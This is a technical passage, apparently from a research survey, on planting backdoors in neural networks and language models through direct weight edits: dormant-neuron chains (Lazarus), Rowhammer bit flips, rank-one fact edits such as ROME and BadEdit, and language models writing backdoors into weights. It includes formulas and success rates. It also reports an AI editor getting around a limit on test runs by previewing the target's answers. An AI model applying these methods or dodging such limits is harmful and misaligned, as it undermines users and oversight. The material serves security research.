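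If an attacker changed only the gate, the up score might be negative when the gate opens, and the neuron would then push the model away from the chosen token. Lazarus avoids this by using the same vector for gate and up. Both scores then equal a single number $z$, and the activation becomes $z^2/(1+e^{-z})$, which is never negative. The activation is about 64 at $z = 8$ and about 0.02 at $z = -8$. Making the shared vector 2.5 times longer changes these scores to 20 and −20, and the activations to 400 and less than a millionth. A long enough vector can make the contrast as large as needed, provided that $z$ is positive on triggered inputs and negative on all others.

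The attacker assigns one neuron to each token of the payload. The first neuron fires when the model has read the trigger and is about to respond, and its down vector raises the logit of the payload's first token. Once the model has written that token, the input to the last layer changes, which activates the second neuron. The neurons fire one after another until the payload is complete.

The core idea is that an attacker can edit dormant neurons individually and chain them to write several tokens. Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, came up with it in February 2026. They call the discovery autonomous but also describe it as the result of a targeted use of the agent. After the discovery, they spent several months formalising the construction, testing it and developing defences.

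### Choosing dormant neurons

Overwriting a neuron removes whatever it did before, so the attacker edits only dormant neurons. To measure dormancy, Zeng and colleagues set the gates of a group of neurons to zero and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. A group is $\kappa$-dormant if the average divergence over a set of benign text positions is at most $\kappa$.

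Testing every group of neurons would take far too long in a layer with more than 12,000 of them. Zeng and colleagues first record the largest contribution each neuron makes to the residual stream on benign text and keep the 256 neurons with the smallest values. They then build the group one neuron at a time, always adding the neuron that keeps the divergence of the whole group lowest. This works better than taking the neurons with the smallest contributions. In two of the three models they tested, Qwen3.6-27B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they could switch off 128 neurons, far more than the six or seven the basic attack needs, and keep the average divergence below 0.001.

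Whether a neuron counts as dormant depends on the text used to test it. A neuron that does nothing on short prompts may matter in a long agent session, so the attacker needs a broad sample of text. For Nemotron, the benign training sample contained about 2.5 million text positions.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per token is enough under certain conditions. Let the payload be the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_P$. Let $h_p$ be the input to the last layer when the trigger is present and the model has already written the first $p-1$ payload tokens. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of inputs at a finite list of benign text positions. The theorem assumes the following:

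- **Independence:** The vectors $h_1, \dots, h_P$ are linearly independent.
- **Reachable tokens:** For each $t_p$ there is a direction $d_p$ in the residual stream along which $t_p$ gets the highest logit.
- **Separability:** For each $p$ there is a direction $u_p$ and a margin $\rho > 0$ such that

$$\langle u_p, h_p\rangle \ge \rho, \qquad \langle u_p, h\rangle \le -\rho \ \text{ for every other } h_q \text{ and every } h \in \mathcal{B}.$$

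To build the backdoor, the attacker sets the gate and up vectors of neuron $p$ to $s\,u_p$ and its down vector to $c\,d_p$, where $s$ and $c$ are positive numbers. On the input $h_p$, the neuron's score is at least $s\rho$, so its activation is at least $(s\rho)^2/2$ and grows without limit as $s$ increases. On every other payload input and every benign input on the list, the score is at most $-s\rho$, so the activation shrinks towards zero as $s$ increases. With a large enough $s$, each neuron makes its token the top prediction on its own input and has almost no effect at the other listed positions.

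The model also outputs the tokens in the right order. Editing the last feed-forward layer doesn't change the input to that layer for a given text, so the attacker can compute all the $h_p$ in advance. Once the model has written $t_1$, the layer's next input is exactly $h_2$, which activates the second neuron, and so on. The proof assumes that the model always picks the token with the highest logit.

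The theorem also limits how much the edit changes the model on benign text. It measures the change by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any set of next tokens. If the overwritten neurons were $\kappa$-dormant, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the attacker can choose the weights so that the average distance over the listed positions is at most

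$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon.$$

The first term accounts for losing the original neurons and follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by KL divergence. The second accounts for the small activations of the new neurons, which the attacker can reduce by increasing $s$. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the first term is about 0.022, so on average the edit shifts the next-token probabilities by little more than two percentage points.

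This is an average over a fixed list of positions, so it doesn't cover other text or rule out that the model sometimes writes the payload without the trigger. The theorem also doesn't show that an attacker needs as many neurons as tokens. The proof of that lower bound requires a further, strong assumption.

Separability is the hardest condition to meet. A suitable direction would always exist if the inputs were linearly independent, but that requires at least as many dimensions as inputs. The residual stream of a language model has only a few thousand dimensions, while the benign sample for Nemotron has millions of positions. Zeng and colleagues tested the assumption indirectly by training linear classifiers to tell triggered from benign contexts using the input to the last layer. The classifiers were more than 96% accurate on all three models, which shows that information about the trigger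 reaches the last layer in a usable form. But the theorem requires every listed position to be on the correct side of a boundary through the origin, and each payload position to be separable from the others as well as from benign text.

Some of the classifiers' accuracy may also come from the text around the trigger, since classifiers given only the text before it still did better than chance. A neuron that responds to the text that usually surrounds the trigger could fire when the trigger is missing.

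### The closed-form edit and its refinement

The experiments don't follow the proof exactly. In the closed-form version, Lazarus-Analytic, the attacker solves a system of linear equations for each shared gate and up vector. The resulting vector responds strongly to the average triggered input and weakly, on average, to benign inputs and the other payload positions, but it isn't guaranteed to give every benign input a negative score. The attacker then lengthens the down vector until the payload token scores highest on the training examples.

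This edit often works, but it can do a lot of damage because some benign inputs still activate the new neurons slightly, and a long down vector amplifies these activations. In one test on Nemotron, with a trigger that appears while the agent is working, the average divergence on benign text was 2.82, which is too high for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful limit.

The refined version, Lazarus-SGD, starts from the closed-form weights and trains only the edited neurons, for 500 steps in the main experiments. The training objective rewards the payload after the trigger. On benign text, it penalises changes in the model's predictions, activity in the edited neurons, and increases in the probability of payload tokens after misleading cues. One such cue is the marker that ends a model's reasoning, which may come just before the payload in the training examples. In the same test on Nemotron,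 refinement reduced the divergence from 2.82 to 0.0022.

Gradient descent also works without starting from the closed-form solution. When Zeng and colleagues began from the neurons' original weights, the success rate on new tasks was between 77.8% and 97.9% for Qwen and Nemotron.

### How often it works

The main tests used a harmless command as the payload. The table shows results for the refined version with triggers that appear while the agent works. A trajectory is a recorded run of the agent. The samples also include ordinary prompts without any agent.

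| Model | Edited neurons | Training samples | Attack success rate | Divergence on benign text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

Additional data mainly helped preserve Nemotron's normal behaviour, while for Qwen it mainly made the backdoor more reliable. Qwen's success rate fell from 98.2% on the validation data, which Zeng and colleagues used to choose the training settings, to 83.7% on the final test. The drop may be partly because the final test included an agent program that was not in the training or validation data.

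The figure of 23 samples understates how much data the attacker needs. It includes only the samples used to adjust the weights, 7 with the trigger and 16 without. Zeng and colleagues had already chosen the seven neurons using the full set of benign training data, and they used a separate validation set to pick the best of 18 training settings. An attacker with only 23 samples in total might do worse.

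The success rates in the table also come from a fairly easy test. The researchers gave the model a recorded context and the correct earlier payload tokens, then checked whether it predicted each next token. In a harder test, they let the edited Nemotron write freely for up to two responses. It still produced the whole payload in 98.7% of runs with this kind of trigger, and in 98.9% when the trigger was a phrase in the user's request. The backdoor whose trigger appears during the agent's work also produced the payload in 0.14% of runs without the trigger, or about 3 of 2,169. The tests on recorded contexts had shown no such leakage.

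Ordinary benchmarks would probably not expose the edit. Qwen solved 65.8% of problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, before the edit and 65.4% or 65.8% after it, depending on the trigger. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the edit and 37 after it. With one attempt at each task, that difference could easily be chance.

A backdoor made this way is rigid because each neuron writes one exact token. Agent programs expect commands in different formats, and a command in the wrong format does nothing. Zeng and colleagues trained a single edit of 60 neurons in Qwen to write the same command in 15 formats. It succeeded in 74.8% of cases with one agent program whose format was in the training data, 26.2% with another, and 40% with a program whose format was not. In most of the failures with the second program, the command was right but the surrounding punctuation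 contained a mistake. A defender can also look for the neurons' unusual weights.

### Flipping bits in memory

Some attackers can change a model's weights without write access to its file. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and repeatedly reading certain rows of cells can flip some bits in neighbouring rows. This technique, known as Rowhammer, needs only a program running on the machine.

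The effect of flipping a bit depends on how the computer stores the weight. In the common 32-bit format, some bits encode the number's exponent. Flipping the lowest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.75 into 1.5, and flipping the highest turns it into about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$. With 8-bit integers, a single flip moves a weight by at most half of its range.

In *TrojViT*, Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022) planted a backdoor in an image transformer for ImageNet by changing 345 bits. The altered model assigned 99.64% of triggered test images to the target class. They used gradient descent to find the new weights, mostly in the last attention layer and the output layer, and dropped changes that were too small to matter. They also optimised the trigger, a set of small patches placed on the parts of the image that most affect the target class. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture, its weights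 and their location in memory, but doesn't need the training data. Zheng and colleagues assumed that Rowhammer can flip any bit the attacker chooses.

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, dispute that assumption. They note that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, that these cells are in different places on every chip, and that hammering also flips bits the attacker did not choose. Needing few bit flips therefore doesn't make an attack practical. OneFlip, a 2025 attack on models with 32-bit weights, needs only one flipped bit, but they say it becomes unreliable when other bits flip too.

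Their own attack first maps which bits flip on a particular chip. It then searches for a placement of the weights in memory where all the flips, including the unwanted ones, together produce a backdoor. On three DDR4 memory chips, it reached a success rate close to 90% while keeping accuracy on clean inputs above 83%. The targets were two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, much smaller than a modern language model.

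The attacker must be able to run programs on the same machine as the model, but does not need administrator rights. They must also know the model's weights, map the memory chip beforehand and influence where the weights are placed in memory. Roy and colleagues consider the attack most realistic for long-running services on shared cloud or edge hardware. The flips change only the copy in memory, so comparing the model file on disk with the original would not reveal them.

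## Rewriting an association the model has stored

Neuron edits overwrite parts of a network that do little. An attacker can also edit a feed-forward layer that the network actively uses, changing its response to one kind of input while leaving its other responses almost unchanged. The method comes from model editing, research on correcting single facts in a language model without retraining it.

### A feed-forward layer as a memory

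The output of a feed-forward layer is $v = Wk$, where the vector $k$ holds the activations of the layer's neurons and the columns of the matrix $W$ are the neurons' output vectors. Geva and colleagues observed in 2021 that such a layer can act as a memory, with $k$ as a key and $v$ as the value stored under it. When a model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", the key would be the activations at "Needle", and the value would be a vector that leads later layers to predict "Seattle".

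In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the layers that matter for such facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 factual statements that it completes correctly. When they added noise to the embedding of the subject, the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored internal vectors to their original values, one at a time. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15 of 48, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. At the same token, restoring the outputs of neighbouring feed-forward layers raised it by up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6.

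"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reads the subject's last token. To test this, the paper introduces Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the matrix $W$ in one such layer. ROME first computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging the activations at its last token over 50 short random openings. It then uses gradient descent, adjusting only the vector $v_*$, to find a value that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it. A penalty keeps the model's general description of the subject from drifting. Finally, ROME uses a formula to update $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$.

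### Deriving the update

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that ordinary text produces, and the columns of $V$ the values stored under them. The new matrix $\hat W$ must return $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly and should otherwise stay as close as possible to the stored values:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

Meng and colleagues assume that the original $W$ is already the best fit to the stored pairs. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero then gives

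$$W K K^\top = V K^\top.$$

The constraint adds a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, to the same condition for the new matrix:

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Write $C = KK^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and therefore

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top.$$

The constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ then fixes the multipliers:

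$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The change to $W$ is the outer product of two vectors, which makes it a rank-one edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this regular form can also reveal which layer someone has edited. The stored values $V$ no longer appear in the formula, so the editor needs to know only $C$, the covariance of the keys computed without subtracting their mean. It measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from a sample of Wikipedia.

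The effect on any other key $k$ follows directly from the formula:

$$\hat W k - W k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*).$$

Every key therefore receives some share of the same change. The share is 1 for $k_*$ itself and 0 for any key with $k_*^\top C^{-1}k = 0$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks $k_*$ along heavily used directions, so the edit relies mostly on directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

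### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has two neurons and ordinary text produces two keys, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then $C$ is the identity matrix. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the stored values are $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$. The editor wants the key $(1,0)$ to return $(0,4)$ instead. The required change is $(0,4) - (2,0) = (-2,4)$, and the formula gives

$$\hat W = W + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

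The first key now returns $(0,4)$. The second key is orthogonal to it and still returns $(0,3)$.

Now suppose ordinary text also produces the key $(1,1)$. The edit above would give this key the full change, because its first entry is 1. With the third key included, the covariance becomes

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and a key $(x,y)$ receives the share $x - y/2$. The key $(1,0)$ still gets the full change, but $(1,1)$ gets only half of it. In exchange, $(0,1)$ gets minus one half and no longer keeps its value exactly. The total squared error on these two keys falls by half. In general, then, two keys don't interfere if they are orthogonal after the correction by $C^{-1}$. Ordinary orthogonality is enough only in special cases, such as the one where $C$ is the identity.

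A real layer has thousands of neurons, but text produces far more keys than that, so some interference is unavoidable. Meng and colleagues measured it by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, in 7,500 tests. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of direct prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about related subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

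An edited fact already resembles a backdoor whose trigger is the subject's name. Zeng and colleagues mention a public 2023 demonstration in which Mithril Security used a rank-one edit to make GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, assert a chosen falsehood. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

### BadEdit: the trigger as a key

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) turned fact editing into a backdoor attack that works on whole tasks. The key is the activations at the trigger, and the value is a vector that makes the attacker's output likely.

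One key is not enough for this. A trigger has to work in any sentence, and the activations at its position vary with the words before it. Li and colleagues therefore take 15 samples of the target task, insert the trigger at a random place in each, and compute a key and a value from every one. They also compute pairs from the clean samples, so that the edit reinforces the right answers when the trigger is absent. The change to a layer's matrix is

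$$\Delta = R_b K_b^\top (C + K_b K_b^\top)^{-1} + R_c K_c^\top (C + K_c K_c^\top)^{-1}.$$

The subscript $b$ marks the triggered samples and $c$ the clean ones. The columns of $R_b$ and $R_c$ are the gaps between the desired and current outputs. The formula comes from MEMIT, a successor to ROME that inserts many facts at once. For a single key $k$ with $q = k^\top C^{-1}k$, the change points in the same direction as ROME's but closes only the fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the gap. Because the formula doesn't require an exact match, several partly conflicting keys can share one matrix. Li and colleagues spread the correction over three consecutive layers and apply the samples in five batches.

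The edit took two minutes for GPT-2 XL and just over six for GPT-J. It changed about 31 million parameters (2% of the total) in GPT-2 XL and 200 million (3%) in GPT-J. Wang and colleagues' edit of a language model changed 0.02%. However, at most 30 pairs of vectors per layer determine all of BadEdit's changes. The count of 15 samples excludes the 100,000 text samples used to estimate $C$, but these are a small obstacle for an attacker because the text is public and Li and colleagues could reuse statistics that others had already computed.

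The main trigger was a meaningless two-letter word. The table shows how often it produced the attacker's output, first right after the edit and then after further training on clean data. The clean data was the task's whole training set for each of the two classification tasks, and a general set of instructions and answers for the other two tasks.

| Task and attacker's output | GPT-2 XL, after the edit | GPT-2 XL, after further training | GPT-J, after the edit | GPT-J, after further training |
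|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2): "negative" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.34% |
| News topics (AG News): "sports" | 99.95% | 99.91% | 100% | 85.13% |
| A person's mother tongue: always the same language | 99.84% | 99.92% | 99.97% | 99.85% |
| Opinions on a topic: a negative reply | 96.40% | 82.50% | 96.92% | 84.39% |

The unedited models gave these outputs for at most 7.53% of triggered inputs, both before and after further training, so little of the success would have occurred without the edit.

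The edit had small side effects. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL classified 86.08% of clean film reviews correctly, compared with 86.12% before the edit. Without examples, its accuracy stayed at 57.80%, but this is weaker evidence because the original model was already close to guessing between two classes. On CoQA, an unrelated set of questions about short texts, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 44.5% to 44.3%. By contrast, fine-tuning the whole model on the same 15 samples lowered that share by about a quarter and reached a success rate of only 73.65% on film reviews.

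The attack also worked on Falcon-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, with success rates from 91.59% to 100%, and lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.2%. Larger models seemed to need more samples. With 5 to 11 samples, the attack succeeded considerably more often on GPT-2 XL than on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, although 15 samples were enough for both.

Rare triggers worked better than common ones. On film reviews, "love" succeeded in 87.28% of cases and "beautiful" in 92.31%, while most of the rare words and phrases reached 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model has learned common words too well, and in too many uses, for an edit to tie them to one output. The success rate also fell, to 61.49% for GPT-2 XL and 58.33% for GPT-J, when the prompt offered "bad" as the label instead of "negative". The edit had apparently linked the trigger partly to the word "negative" rather than to the idea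 of a negative review.

### Images and longer text

The lookup table in "Backdoor in Seconds", Guo and colleagues' attack on image models, also stores keys and values, with the trigger patch as the key and the target image as the value. Because the table is separate from the matrices that hold the model's other knowledge, adding an entry can't disturb what the model has stored. The only side effect comes from clean images that happen to match the key. These matches lowered accuracy by up to 1.99 points when the trigger was a white square, but didn't lower it when the square was grey.

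The table also worked in models that write captions or generate variations of an image. Guo and colleagues also added entries that map sketches to ordinary images, which raised an image transformer's accuracy on sketches from 41.65% to 50.29%. An attacker could advertise this improvement as the reason for the table. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that defenders can easily detect added parameters. Changing an existing matrix avoids this weakness because the matrix keeps its original shape.

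*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also edits matrices, but to change generated text. The edited model is meant to do the task it was given and add harmful content. A small language model picks a trigger word that fits the user's instruction, so the trigger stands out less than a meaningless string. The key combines the trigger with the word before it, and a batch of 5 to 30 samples sets the new value in several layers.

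In tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, the attacker's content appeared in 91.6% to 98.0% of triggered news summaries. Without the trigger, it appeared in at most 1.4% of outputs on any task. On factual questions, the success rate fell from about 94% with up to 20 samples to 62.8% with 30. Qiu and colleagues counted success generously, accepting any output in which a keyword search, GPT-4 or a human reviewer found the intended kind of content. Some outputs repeated the preset phrase in full, some kept only part of its sentence structure, and others dropped the phrase and produced related content.

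Other edits of this family make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The effect of earlier edits often lapsed partway through an answer. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) raised success rates by about 10% over those edits. *SafetyEdit* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results in most comparisons on four open-weight models, with generally small changes in behaviour when the trigger is absent.

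### Do the edits survive further training?

Li and colleagues present persistence as one of BadEdit's main strengths, but they tested it only on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Later research on ordinary fact edits gives reason for caution about that claim. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compared several editing methods and found that, in three of four kinds of fine-tuning, models lost facts inserted by ROME or MEMIT most easily. The models' original knowledge remained fairly stable.

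Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and training method. Most edits decayed, but how much depended on the model. When they inserted 100 facts with MEMIT and then fine-tuned all the weights on unrelated reasoning questions, the share of successful edits barely changed in GPT-2 XL (from 80.0% to 81.2%) or GPT-J (from 99.1% to 98.0%), but fell from 86.0% to 22.7% in Llama 2. Li and colleagues' persistence results come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two models in which full fine-tuning did the least damage to MEMIT edits, so they may not hold for newer models.

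Lighter forms of training do less harm to edits in Llama 2. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, reduced the success of the same 100 edits only to 76.3%. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues' backdoors in Llama 2 still succeeded in 91.6% to 98.2% of cases after training with QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA. A backdoor may also last longer than an edited fact because the attacker can choose a trigger that rarely occurs in the training data. No experiment has yet compared backdoors and edited facts under the same conditions.

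### Where the approach breaks

A weakness of the linear formula is that a word similar to the trigger can partly change the layer's output. If the similar word produces a key with a share of 0.6, the output moves 60% of the way from its old value towards the attacker's. The matrix has no threshold to prevent this, unlike the nine-pixel detector described earlier, whose bias sets one. Whether a partial change alters the answer depends on the later layers. Meng and colleagues found some leakage to related subjects. Li and colleagues tested inputs without the trigger but none with a word that resembles it, so the precision of their trigger is unknown. They also expect difficulty with triggers such as grammatical patterns, which have no single token from which to take a key.

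Long outputs are hard to control because the edit acts mainly at the trigger's position. It can make a word or an opening phrase very likely, but the model then continues in its own way, as in the drifting outputs from Qiu and colleagues' tests. Zeng and colleagues note that edits of this kind lose exact control over individual tokens as the target gets longer, so their own attack uses a separate neuron for each token. Losing this control matters little if the attacker wants a hostile tone, but a command with one wrong character may not run. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (May 2026) still described BadEdit's performance on more complex generation as an open question.

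Each edit slightly disturbs other keys, so damage to the model's other abilities grows with the number of edits. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) cites earlier findings that models degrade under long sequences of ROME or MEMIT edits. Edits also become less reliable as their number grows. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT succeeded for 80.0% of facts when it inserted 100 and for 62.6% when it inserted 10,000. One backdoor made from 15 samples is far below that scale, but Li and colleagues checked only two unrelated tasks, both with short answers, which could miss a decline in longer writing. Human raters in Meng and colleagues' study found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models edited by a restricted form of fine-tuning.

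These attacks require a person to make several choices for each model. Li and colleagues edited layers 15 to 17 in GPT-2 XL, 5 to 7 in GPT-J, and 10 and 11 in the larger Llama 2. Almost any layers between 15 and 35 worked in GPT-2 XL, but edits to the first ten or last five were much less effective. The number of batches mattered even more. In the mother-tongue task, eight triggers had success rates between 0% and 76% with two batches and between 86% and 100% with five. The attacker must also choose which token supplies the key and which formula changes the matrix, choices that Wang and colleagues left to a language model.

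## Language models that write the weight changes themselves

In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model makes the choices that BadEdit leaves to the attacker. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which gave only harmless examples. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, groups these examples into reading, writing and editing. GPT-6 Astra read the weights of a small network and named the game that the network played. It wrote game-playing networks from scratch, including the Breakout network described earlier and one with 1.5 million parameters that plays Go. It also repaired a network that was failing to control a simulated car. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, it did this in a single reply that changed 3.5%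 of the weights. Another edit raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on a set of competition mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

Critics soon narrowed these claims, and researchers at the Alan Turing Institute collected the objections in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Most of the MIT experiments ran only once. Astra could use Python in all the language-model experiments and could also run Qwen. The edit to Qwen mainly stopped the model from getting stuck in loops, and the gain shrank sharply with different sampling settings.

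The same researchers repeated the Breakout experiment and got scores of 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original. To rule out recall from training data, they asked for networks that play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else, and these averaged 515. Two language models then translated one of Astra's networks back into a short program that made the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. The researchers concluded that Astra designs a program and compiles it into weights. It did much worse at recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%.

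This limitation gives little protection against backdoors, because a backdoor with a fixed trigger is a very short program that chooses a particular class whenever the trigger is present. The target model can already classify ordinary inputs, which is the difficult part.

### No examples and no test runs

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could write that program into three trained classifiers. The first was a small network of about 235,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. The second was ResNet-18, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the third was Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. The image triggers were small white squares in the lower right corner, and the text trigger was one ordinary word at the end of the article.

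The language model that changed the weights, called the editor, worked without task examples, test runs or gradients. It could see Qwen's vocabulary, and for the two image classifiers it could consult public reference material. Testing began only after the editor had returned the new weights, so it could not use the results to correct mistakes.

The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the clean accuracy, for the model that each editor returned.

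| Editor | Digits | Photographs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.58% / 94.99% | 1.29% / 91.96% | 0.94% / 94.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% / 94.99% | 100% / 90.53% | 100% / 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% / 94.99% | 100% / 83.54% | 0.88% / 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% / 94.99% | 100% / 85.83% | 0.94% / 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% / 94.99% | 100% / 69.47% | 3.45% / 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% / 94.99% | 1.29% / 91.60% | 0.99% / 94.75% |

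All five editors succeeded on the digit network, but only Astra succeeded on all three targets. Astra also planted the backdoor in two other versions of the Qwen model, again with 100% success. For comparison, Wang and colleagues planted the same backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned data. Fine-tuning had a success rate of 100% on the news task but only 94.58% on the photographs.

Astra changed 0.02% of the parameters in the fine-tuned Qwen, 0.75% in ResNet-18 (83,407) and six parameters in the digit network. The nine-pixel detector described earlier needs eleven parameters (nine input weights, a bias and an outgoing weight), so Astra must have reused existing weights or built a detector that checks only part of the square. A partial detector would pass the ordinary tests, because handwritten digits rarely reach the corner of the image. The instruction asked that white pixels elsewhere have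 no effect, but Wang and colleagues report no measurements on incomplete or displaced squares.

Of the four successful edits to ResNet-18, DeepSeek's changed the fewest parameters (29,769) but did the most damage. The edited model assigned 24.41% of untriggered images from other classes to the attacker's class, up from 1.11%. On the news task, Hy4 changed more than 11 million parameters without producing a backdoor.

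These results describe the models that the editors returned. Wang and colleagues lacked complete records of repeated requests, so nobody can calculate from their data how often Astra would succeed if asked again or how often an editor would refuse.

### Allowing examples and test runs

DeepSeek's failure on the news task did not mean that it was unable to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the same editor, set to low reasoning effort, about 770 labelled reviews and a limited number of runs of the target. The editor could also test each attempt on a hidden set of 256 reviews to find out whether the edit was good enough to submit. It still could not use gradients, and nobody told it which layer to change or how.

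Liu and colleagues targeted Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B, which classified reviews as positive or negative. They ran 18 sessions, three per model on film reviews from IMDb and three per model on business reviews from Yelp. On average, the backdoor worked in 99.2% of cases on new reviews from the same site and 97.6% on reviews from the other site. The lowest average was 91.4%, for SmolLM3-3B edited on Yelp and tested on IMDb, with large differences between the three sessions. The average session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74.

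The editor's first edits had success rates between 66.7% and 89.8% on the reviews it could see, but they also changed many answers when the input contained something similar to the trigger. It revised its edit several times per session, using the test runs to find out what had gone wrong. In one session it reversed a sign by mistake, which cut the success rate to zero, and then corrected the error.

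Those test runs were probably a large part of why DeepSeek succeeded here. The targets, tasks and triggers also differed from Wang and colleagues' setup, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the test runs. In early trials with unrestricted Python, the editor sometimes got around the limit on test runs by multiplying recorded activations by the weights on the CPU, which let it preview the target's answers. Liu and colleagues then built an interface that blocked such calculations.

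In 17 of 18 sessions, the editor ended up editing the last transformer layer. By that layer, attention has combined the trigger with the text around it, which makes the trigger easier to distinguish from similar strings. In one Llama session, the gap between the exact trigger and similar strings was 1.5 to 5 times the reference level in the first layer and 60 times in the last. The one edit to a middle layer needed a much larger change to the weights and lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems by 6.25 points.

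Most of the edits were low-rank changes to the output matrix of a feed-forward network, like those in the previous section. The editor pointed the added output towards the answer "Negative" and away from "Positive". It then solved a linear system so that the edit responded strongly to the exact trigger and barely to other inputs.

One session on Llama ended with a much sparser edit, in which the editor rewrote a single neuron. This changed 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the model, and the backdoor worked on 99.8% of IMDb reviews and all Yelp reviews. The edit resembles Lazarus, an attack in which Zeng and colleagues edited dormant neurons. According to Wang and colleagues, the core idea of Lazarus emerged with the help of a coding agent.

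### Near-miss triggers and errors that cancel out

Liu and colleagues wanted the backdoor to respond to one exact string. Their trigger was a single section sign (§) directly after the cue that asks for the sentiment. A positive review should then receive the label "Negative", and a negative review should keep it. They tested every review in six conditions:

- no section sign at all
- one sign inside the review
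- two signs in a row after the cue
- one sign followed by a full stop after the cue
- two signs separated by a space after the cue
- the exact trigger

The labels should stay correct in the first five conditions. An edit that responds to any section sign would fail four of them, and an edit that responds to any sign after the cue would fail three. Both edits would still have a perfect attack success rate and perfect clean accuracy, because neither measure includes near misses. This matters to an attacker because a backdoor that responds to near misses is more likely to go off by accident and be noticed.

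Errors also have to be counted separately for each class. For condition $c$ and true class $y$, Liu and colleagues compute

$$\Delta e_{c,y} = (\text{error rate after the edit}) - (\text{error rate before the edit}).$$

Suppose two signs in a row activate the edit weakly, so that every review moves slightly towards "Negative". Among 1,000 positive reviews, 40 borderline ones now get the wrong label. Among 1,000 negative reviews, 40 that the model used to misread as positive now get the right one. Overall accuracy stays the same, even though 80 answers have changed. When the two groups are counted separately, the error rate rises by 4 percentage points for positive reviews and falls by 4 for negative ones.

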